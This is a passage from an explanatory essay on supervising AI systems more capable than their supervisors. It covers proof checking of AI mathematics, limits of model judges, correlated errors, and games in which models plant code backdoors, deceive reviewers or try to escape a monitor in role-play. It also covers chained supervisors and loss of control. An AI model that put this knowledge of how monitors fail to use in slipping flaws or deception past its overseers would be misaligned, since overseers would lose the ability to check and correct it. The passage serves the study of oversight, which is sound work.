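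*Vingean uncertainty* is uncertainty about what a more capable agent will do, combined with confidence about the outcome. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it with chess. A beginner who could predict every move of the chess engine Stockfish could play those moves and would be just as good. So a beginner must be unsure about the moves, perhaps spreading the probability over twenty or thirty legal ones, but can still be almost certain that Stockfish will win.

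A beginner who lacks the chess knowledge to predict Stockfish's moves can still predict that it will win, given its record in past games and the fact that it is designed to win. If Stockfish gives up its queen for no visible reason, a sensible beginner concludes that the sacrifice probably works. The beginner could conclude very little if an engine with an unknown goal made the same move in the same position. Vingean reasoning can justify trust in an action that the supervisor doesn't understand, but only if the supervisor already has good reason to trust the system's goal.

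### Must a controller match what it controls?

Two results from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals, seem to rule out weak supervisors altogether. W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Imagine a table with a row for each disturbance that might occur, a column for each response the controller can make, and an outcome in every cell. Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice. Then, however well the controller chooses,

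number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

With twelve disturbances and three responses, the controller can't keep the number of outcomes below four. If there were only three outcomes, each response could deal with at most three disturbances, because a fourth would give a fourth outcome in that response's column. The three responses would cover only nine of the twelve disturbances.

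A steering agent that can only accept or reject has two responses, while the coding system can produce an enormous number of programs. But the law counts responses, not competence, and a very long lookup table has plenty of variety without understanding anything. The assumption about columns also fails for the response that matters most for safety. If the agent halts the migration before it touches the live database, the company keeps its old billing system, whatever the coding system was about to do. That column has the same outcome in every row, so one response is enough for any number of disturbances, provided that the switch works and the agent presses it in time.

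Ashby's law matters more when the company wants a particular result. Picking one design out of a million takes about twenty yes-or-no decisions. If the supervisor makes fewer, the coding system makes the remaining choices, which may be fine if most of the remaining designs are good. Written goals, examples and tests also settle some of these decisions, so the supervisor doesn't have to make them all by approving or rejecting work.

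The other result is in a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, measured by its entropy, and prove that the simplest of these always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Its response is therefore a function of the state, and they call this function a model. This is a much weaker sense of "model" than the usual one. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it contains such a function, and so does a regulator that does the same thing in every state, if that is optimal.

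John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this criticism in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a more substantive version. In his version, the regulator has to store what it has observed in a limited memory before it learns which of many possible tasks it will face. To do well at all of them, it has to keep everything its observations reveal about the system that could affect any of them. A steering agent is in a somewhat similar position because it can't know in advance which decisions the project will require. It probably needs a fairly rich model of the software and its uses, but neither theorem implies that it needs to be able to write the software.

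### Can people check an output powerful enough to matter?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky claims that people couldn't check the kind of output that would make a powerful AI worth building. He has in mind a plan for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already carry out such an act themselves, the plan must rely on something the AI knows and they don't, so they can't work out all its results from their own knowledge. He adds that if people could foresee every effect of an AI's actions, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field, because they couldn't do this even with an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

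Some powerful outputs are easy to check, such as the factors of a huge number. Yudkowsky claims that no easily checked output would be enough to save the world safely.

Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the claim is probably wrong and that Yudkowsky is certainly too confident in it. He says research and development in almost any field shows that checking is much easier than producing. He also rejects the focus on pivotal acts, arguing that an AI could instead contribute to alignment research and human researchers could evaluate its ideas as they evaluate each other's.

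They are partly talking about different things. A plan that runs in the world gets one attempt, while researchers can spend months testing an idea, questioning its author and trying it on a small system. Christiano's analogy is persuasive for research ideas. It is weaker support for supervising a system that may be trying to mislead its reviewers, because researchers have mostly checked the work of colleagues who are trying to be right and who tend to be about as able as their reviewers.

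Wentworth accepts that some checking is easy but doubts that non-experts can buy research they couldn't do. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argues that hiring an AI has the same difficulty as hiring a person, because clients who don't understand the problem can't say what they need or distinguish good work from work that looks good. His earlier essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) uses the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. In the same year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his family by giving them cowpox. The king could have paid for any treatment, but he had no way to pick the one that worked from among the useless ones.

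Another of Wentworth's examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows air out of the window and so draws warm air in through gaps in the room. Buyers rate these machines highly because they can feel the cold air but not how much cooler a better design would have made the room. Christiano disputed how much cooling the design wastes.

The smallpox example also partly supports Christiano. A physician who could never have thought of using cowpox could have tested it by giving it to some people and counting how many later caught smallpox. That test requires time, a willingness to try strange ideas, and a disease with obvious symptoms. So whether a supervisor can judge work without the producer's expertise depends largely on whether flaws become apparent before anyone relies on the work. Flaws in alignment research might not become apparent until somebody has used it on a powerful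 system.

### What a proof checker settled in 2026

Checking work should be easier than producing it in mathematics, if it is anywhere. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, reviewers took about two months to find a critical gap, and he spent another year repairing it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how, 31 years after the repaired proof appeared, dozens of agents running on the company's model Claude rewrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean. The work took 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, and produced 13 million lines of code containing 29,500 intermediate theorems.

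Nobody will read all 13 million lines of the proof with care, and nobody has to. The theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, fits on one line. A separate program confirmed that the formal statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has no unproved placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, accepted the result.

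The checker must also be sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a nonsensical proof of that theorem pass when the check relied on code outside Lean's kernel.

#### The right theorem with the wrong explanation

OpenAI's claim on 8 September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem was harder to assess. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that some ten thousand agents found a proof in 88 hours and a second model translated it into Lean in 17 more. By 20 September, its author had found no announcement that anyone outside the company had confirmed that the formal statements matched the problem Clay had set. Unlike Fermat's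 theorem, the problem can't be stated with whole numbers alone. A formal version has to define what counts as a smooth solution and how the fluid behaves far away, and if a definition were wrong, a correct proof would prove a different theorem.

Even when the theorem is the right one, the checker may have verified a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin with a small example of this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that wrongly factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, and asked the model to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof even though the argument the model had been given was wrong.

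Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes material. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result contains. The closest Lean version needs five because its proof is different, so its result is weaker. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

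A steering agent could be in the same situation. Suppose the coding system submits a proof that its payment code is safe, along with a readable explanation. The proof passes, but the explanation describes a different argument, so the agent learns the wrong reason why the code is safe. The code works until someone changes a part that was described as unimportant in the explanation.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so we can infer little from it about how hard it is to check one lemma. When they named the lemma with the extra derivative and asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

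| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal theorem follow from the axioms? | Lean's kernel |
| Is it the theorem people meant? | Someone who knows the problem, or a program if a trusted formal statement exists |
| Is the argument in the written paper correct? | Readers, unless each step matches the formal proof |
| Does anyone understand why it is true? | Readers |

#### How OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have fared

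In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review. Eight months later, OpenAI published hundreds of such attempts at once, covering 372 problems according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release included Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time on average.

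Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's repository had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned there that some of the others "could have issues". Fortnow's *OpenAI Math* (2026) quotes this warning and catalogues the results in computer science and neighbouring fields, marking which have Lean proofs.

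Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. One had a wrong sign that made its argument invalid, and the other two relied on something built in the first. Lean would have rejected a formal version of the invalid argument. OpenAI revised 14 others and said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Those are small numbers out of 722, but they count only the errors found so far. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If the model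 solved 350 of them and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest, 36 or 37 of its results would be wrong, more than 9% of its apparent successes. So a system that attempts thousands of problems can be right about most of what it submits and still leave its reviewers dozens of errors to find.

Reviewers have been slow to find them, partly because many of the papers are hard to read. One of the most prominent results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the proof still hadn't been verified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

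In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about results from an unreleased OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model that OpenAI sells to the public, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". Either the unreleased model had produced nonsense or the public one had failed to follow a correct proof, and readers can't determine which from the verdict alone.

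The argument over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about what the theorem means. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, and gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly check that the Lean statements agree with the prose. He rejects the claim that the material solves half of the Clay problem on the subject. Woit is only one critic, and a harsh one, but Lean can't resolve his complaint because he disputes whether the objects in the theorem are the ones physicists care about.

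### How much better are models at checking than at producing?

Song, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to measure the difference in *Mind the Gap* (2024). A model answers each question many times, scores its own answers, and keeps the ones it rates highly. Then

generation–verification gap = average quality of the answers it keeps − average quality of all its answers

If 40% of a model's answers are right and 55% of the ones it keeps are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the 60 points of possible improvement, which gives a relative gap of 25%. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones has a gap of zero.

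They found that the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the base model, at least when the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. There was almost no gap on factual questions, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't recognise the right date either. More surprisingly, only the largest models gained much from checking their own Sudoku solutions, although checking a grid is easy for a person or a ten-line program. When the team retrained models on the answers they had kept and repeated the process, the gains mostly stopped after two or three rounds.

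Those models are old, but the Sudoku result is still a useful warning. Complexity theory describes how many steps a check requires, but a particular network may still get those steps wrong.

Two studies from 2025 looked at judges other than the model itself. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined the scores of many imperfect judges, weighted by their estimated accuracy, to choose among answers by Llama 3.3 70B. None of the judges was larger than Llama. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about the same as o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared 37 models on nine sets of questions. Models were especially useful for checking answers from other model families. Post-training made them more useful for this but reduced what they gained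 by checking their own answers. Mathematics and logic were the easiest subjects to check.

This suggests that the billing company should choose a steering agent from a different family than the coding system, and preferably several. But these questions mostly had short answers that the experimenters already knew. On whole software tasks, the reviewing copies that Kaddour and colleagues tested did little better than chance. The best of them, GPT-5.2-Codex, compared solutions to different tasks. If it could compare two independent attempts at the same task equally well, submitting the attempt it preferred would raise the success rate from 35% to only about 39%, while a perfect reviewer would raise it to 58%.

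## How does a model's judgement hold up as the judged system gets stronger?

Suppose the billing company upgrades its coding system every few months but keeps the same steering agent. The agent reads code as well as before, but its verdicts may become less useful with each upgrade. The size of the decline depends on how often the agent is wrong and whether it makes mistakes in the same places as the coding system.

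Models tend to be poor judges of tasks they perform badly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared pairs of revised answers, one written with a user's feedback and one without. It preferred the version written with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could have improved the answer itself, but only 72.2% of the time where it couldn't. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model's judgements were still informative on answers it could not have improved itself.

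It also matters whether a judge errs by approving too much or by rejecting too much. *Coding Triangle* (2025) had models judge test cases for programming problems. QwQ-32B judged official test cases, which were all correct, with up to 90% accuracy. When a model judged test cases it had written itself, most of its mistakes were approving incorrect ones. A steering agent built on the same model as the coding system may also approve too much.

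Model judges do well on some tasks. The best judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) was 90.9% accurate at deciding whether an agent had completed a task on a phone, and its estimates of the success rates of 24 agents closely tracked those of human judges. Phone tasks are relatively easy to judge because a finished task usually leaves a visible result, such as an appointment in the calendar. A judge's capability also doesn't explain every shortfall. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found that nine models acting as safety monitors failed to use much of the evidence in front of them, and found no clear link between this failure and how capable the models were.

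### How many expert checks can a judge replace?

To find out what share of the coding system's modules are sound, the company could pay experts to check a random sample. It could save money by having the steering agent judge all the modules and using the experts only to measure how far off the agent's verdicts are. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and in its simplest form

estimate = agent's approval rate on all modules + (experts' approval rate − agent's approval rate) on the sample

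If the agent approves 92% of all modules, and on the sample it approves 4 percentage points more than the experts do, the estimate is 88%. The correction removes the agent's bias on average, but it is uncertain because the sample is small. If the agent judges well, the correction is less uncertain, so the company needs fewer expert checks.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the saving. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the judged system's outputs are, the best unbiased estimate is no more precise than one from twice as many expert checks and no judge. The judge can therefore save at most half the expert labels, however many verdicts it gives. (The theorem assumes that the judge is right at least half the time and that the checked modules are a simple random sample.)

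The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With n expert checks,

equivalent number of expert checks ≤ n / (1 − ρ²)

and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half for such a judge. Suppose 90% of the modules are sound and the agent is right about 90% of them. In the best case, it catches every flawed module, which is 10% of the total, and all its mistakes are sound modules that it rejects, another 10%. An approval from this agent is always right, but a rejection is right only half the time, so the company learns no more about a rejected module than it would from a coin toss. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert checks are worth at most 180. The judge's own mistakes are as common as the flaws it is looking for.

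If the coding system improves and the agent doesn't, the agent's mistakes come to outnumber the flaws. The formulas in the proof give these limits for an agent that is always right 80% of the time:

| Share of modules that are sound | Most that 100 expert checks can be worth |
|---|---|
| 80% | 160 |
| 90% | 135 |
| 95% | 119 |
| 99% | 104 |

By the last row, the agent saves the company almost nothing. A judge can do better if it makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, an extension of the theorem puts the limit at four times as many checks. When the company uses prediction-powered inference, the limit of two still applies to a judge that gives probabilities instead of a plain yes or no.

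Dorner and colleagues also measured the saving with the leading models of 2024 as judges, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and on chatbot answers that experts had compared. The saving was usually well below a factor of two, even for some judges that were slightly stronger than the model they judged. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when a leading model judged a far weaker one. Those models are out of date, but the theorem does not depend on which models are involved.

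The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the work, because then a weak judge, such as a proof checker, can be right more often than a strong system. The theorem also concerns averages over many outputs, so it doesn't limit how useful the agent can be at finding the flaw in one module. But the method depends on experts who can tell a sound module from a flawed one. If they can't judge the coding system's work either, the company can't measure the agent's bias.

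#### Ranking systems backwards

A company that skips the expert checks and trusts the judge may choose the wrong coding system. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Systems A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 more right while B gets 10 more. The judge marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives A 95% and B 90%, although their true scores are 85% and 90%. Among systems that correctly answer every question the judge does, the more accurate ones get lower scores.

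Real systems don't improve that neatly. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of the test questions correctly, rank the ten best models on that test. Its ranking was scrambled rather than reversed. They also simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random, and it preserved the true ranking almost perfectly. A judge with many random errors can therefore be better for ranking than one with fewer errors that favor the answers it would give itself.

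Correcting a known bias by hand can make a model's judgements worse. Judges often favour long answers, and one remedy is to adjust for length. The 2026 paper *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that this helped on a test where length had nothing to do with quality. On another test, where better answers also tended to be longer, it lowered the share of the two best answers that the method found from 58% to 52%. To tell which situation applies, someone has to know which answers are better.

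### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two models can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different questions, or on exactly the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of the difference called CAPA. For multiple-choice questions,

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

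Observed agreement is the average probability, across questions, that the two models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models that are as accurate as these two but err independently. Such models agree when both are right or when both happen to pick the same wrong option.

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They will choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they instead agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. CAPA is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if they always give the same answer with certainty. An older measure was based only on whether both models were right or both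 wrong, so two models that always chose different wrong options counted as perfectly alike.

The team then had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions in 14 subjects, without an answer key. The team knew the models' actual accuracy from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

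All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, whichever company had made those models, so favouritism towards a model's own family doesn't explain the whole pattern. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the link remained significant for every judge after the team controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The link was generally stronger for smaller judges. A likely reason for it is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own judgement, so it approves wrong answers that it would also have given.

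#### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of other developers' models in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to account for the trend. The team couldn't establish a cause, and they studied only multiple-choice questions.

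*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In its most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison with humans is loose because surprising events make all good forecasters wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from earlier research with other questions.

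If errors are this similar, a panel of judges will add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

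*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges that apply written marking criteria. A specialised decision model made 92 errors on a set of medical answers. Three general language models repeated 55.8% of those wrong verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the tests in the paper, the middle verdict of the three language models was never more accurate than the best single judge, though the comparison favours that judge because the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

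These findings qualify the earlier advice to use several steering agents from different families. In the experiment where a group of weak judges did well, each judge was weighted by its estimated accuracy, unlike in a plain vote. Using different families also helps only if their models make different mistakes. The company can check this by planting flaws in some code and seeing which ones each candidate misses.

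#### Do safety methods fail together?

The same arithmetic applies to methods for making AI systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent harm. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures always coincide, the risk is still 10%.

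Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, debate and the Scientist AI design described earlier, against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. One condition is a sudden jump in capability, which could take a system past the level at which several of the techniques work. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure conditions, but that these conditions vary enough between techniques to make some combinations worthwhile. They argued for this conclusion without measuring how often real methods fail together, so their work gives no estimate of the actual risk.

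They also suggest that researchers should sometimes prefer a less reliable method that fails in different cases. Suppose the billing company's first check misses 10% of flaws. Adding a second check that misses 20%, independently of the first, reduces the total missed to 2%. A second check that misses only 5% would leave 5% undetected if the first check missed all the same flaws.

### When flaws become rare

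A better coding system makes fewer mistakes, and this alone makes the steering agent's alarms less trustworthy. Suppose the agent catches 95% of flawed modules and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 1% of the modules are flawed, then out of 10,000 modules

- 100 are flawed, and the agent flags 95 of them
- 9,900 are sound, and the agent flags 495 of them

The agent raises 590 alarms, and 95 of them, about 16%, are right. If 10% of the modules were flawed, 68% of the alarms would be right. If only 0.1% were flawed, fewer than 2% would be. The agent is equally good in all three cases, but the people who answer its alarms would have good reason to trust it if 10% of the modules were flawed, and might soon ignore it if only 0.1% were.

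Whether it is good enough for 16% of alarms to be correct depends on what happens after an alarm. Only 5 of the 9,410 modules the agent approved are flawed, so the flaw rate has fallen from 1% to about 0.05%. That is an excellent result if someone can recheck a flagged module in a few minutes. But if every alarm halts the migration, 495 needless halts will end the experiment. For half of the alarms to be correct, the agent would have to flag fewer than 1% of sound modules while still catching 95% of flawed ones.

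A second judge could recheck the alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 78% of the alarms that both judges raise will be right. If it instead repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, close to the rate in the study of medical answers, the share falls to about 27%.

Rare flaws also distort estimates of how good the coding system is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation pipelines either take judges' verdicts as the truth or correct them only roughly. In the example, taking the verdicts as the truth would give a flaw rate of 5.9% instead of the true 1%. Anyone who knew the agent's two error rates could recover the true figure, since (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 1%. But the company measured those rates on the old coding system, and they may not hold for the new one.

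### Supervision as a contest between unequal players

Single accuracy figures don't show how fast supervision deteriorates as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by treating supervision as a game. One player is the supervisor, and the other is an opponent that tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles and gets an Elo rating for each, as chess players do. The ratings predict who will win:

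supervisor's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating) / 400))

A supervisor with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. A supervisor rated 400 points higher wins 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The team measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Models too weak to play gain nothing from small improvements in general ability. Above some threshold, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed amount of skill at the game. Models that play perfectly can't improve. The team tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The results roughly followed the three stages.

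The slope of the middle stage matters most for supervision. If supervisors improve faster than opponents as both become more capable, progress in AI makes supervision easier, and if opponents improve faster it makes supervision harder. Engels and colleagues measured both slopes in four games:

| Game | What the supervisor does | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the killer among them | Both sides improve, supervisors faster |
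| Debate | A judge reads two opposing arguments and picks the right side | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a hidden malfunction | Both sides improve, opponents faster |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Supervisors improve, opponents stay about the same |

(Whether debate helps a weak judge more than having no help is a separate question.)

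Backdoor Code is closest to the billing project, and it has the worst trend. Besides getting past the reviewer, the opponent had to alter the program so that it still passed its normal tests but malfunctioned on an input the opponent had chosen. Weak models often failed at that. Among backdoors that worked, those by stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer, so the steep slope reflects better programming rather than better deception. That is still a warning about capable systems, but it is weak evidence about whether a reviewer can spot a well-made backdoor.

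#### Chains of supervisors

Some proposals bridge a large gap in capability with a chain of systems. Each system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next supervisor. Wyeth's series of advisers, discussed earlier, is one example. Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain helps. Shorter steps make each contest easier for the supervisor, but every step has to succeed, so each extra step adds another chance to fail.

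Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supervisor has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and that the first supervisor in the chain is 400 points less capable than the final system. Suppose also that game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and that the steps are independent.

| Steps in the chain | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
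|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 points | 88% | 37% |

With one step, the gap exactly cancels the supervisor's advantage. Two steps work best. Longer chains do worse because every step, however small, fails at least one time in eleven, the failure rate of a supervisor with a 400-point advantage over an opponent no more capable than itself. A reliable chain therefore requires a much larger advantage. In this example, a 99% chance of success would require about 1,120 points.

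If supervisors have no advantage over opponents of equal ability, a chain of steps succeeds less often than a single step. One 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed less than 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case when both slopes equal one.

They then applied the same method to the slopes they had measured. For a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success is 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's higher figure means little, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

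#### What the games leave out

The 14 models in the study spanned 274 points of general ability, so all the estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending straight lines beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents got past the weakest reviewers only about half the time. The reviewers' predicted 10% success rate is for a gap that nobody tested. The study also used models available in early 2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones.

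The opponents deceived their supervisors because they were prompted to. A system that had learned deception in training might be better at it or behave in ways the supervisor wouldn't think to check. In Wargames, a third model wrote the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, it made the AI's target for manipulation a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, a name that seems to come from a character on a chatbot website. Such habits in the third model, rather than either player's skill, may have decided some games.

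The calculation also assumes that when a supervisor wins one game, its opponent becomes a trustworthy supervisor for the next step in the chain. But catching a backdoor doesn't make the system that wrote it honest. Someone would have to retrain or replace that system and then establish that the result is safe, and the games don't include that work.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent steps could make the estimated odds of success too low or too high. Shared blind spots are bad for a panel, where one alert judge is enough to catch a flaw, but they can raise the odds for a chain, where every step must succeed. If the four steps in the example all failed in the same circumstances, the chain would succeed 85% of the time instead of 52%. But an error that one supervisor passes on could make the next step harder, which would lower the odds.

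The risk of losing control accumulates over successive generations of systems. Engels and colleagues propose measuring a "control half-life", the time after which there is a 50% chance that people have permanently lost control. If each new generation carried a 10% risk of permanent loss, the half-life would be between six and seven generations.

Research from 2026 has mostly cited this framework rather than tested it. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception between negotiating models of unequal ability, uses it as background, and Overman and Bayati list it as related work. No replication with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody knows whether the slopes have changed. Evidence from practice is also limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.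 It classifies monitoring agents while they work as a form of control and counts it separately.

The billing company could measure its own slopes without waiting for a replication. It could plant flaws in finished modules, have several generations of models review them, and plot the number of flaws each model finds against its capability. It could get the other slope by doing the same with several generations of coding systems, each asked to hide a flaw. Comparing the slopes would give some warning of whether the next upgrade is likely to be too capable for the steering agent to supervise, at least for the kinds of flaw the company thought to include.

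## What can people still oversee when they cannot follow the work?

If the coding system becomes too capable for the steering agent to supervise, the company can have its own staff supervise it instead. They might work alone or use the steering agent as an assistant, but they would be judging work they couldn't have produced and may not be able to follow.

### Working with an unreliable model

In 2021 Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to study this problem before models outperform everyone. The experimenter picks a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists grade the result at the end.

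In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the specialists. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU. Another five answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was not enough time to read the story. Both groups could chat with a model that often made mistakes.

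| Questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the model alone and much better than they did alone. But the experiment was small, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best scorer in each group because those two outperformed the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote gave an answer the maximum confidence of 99%, that answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

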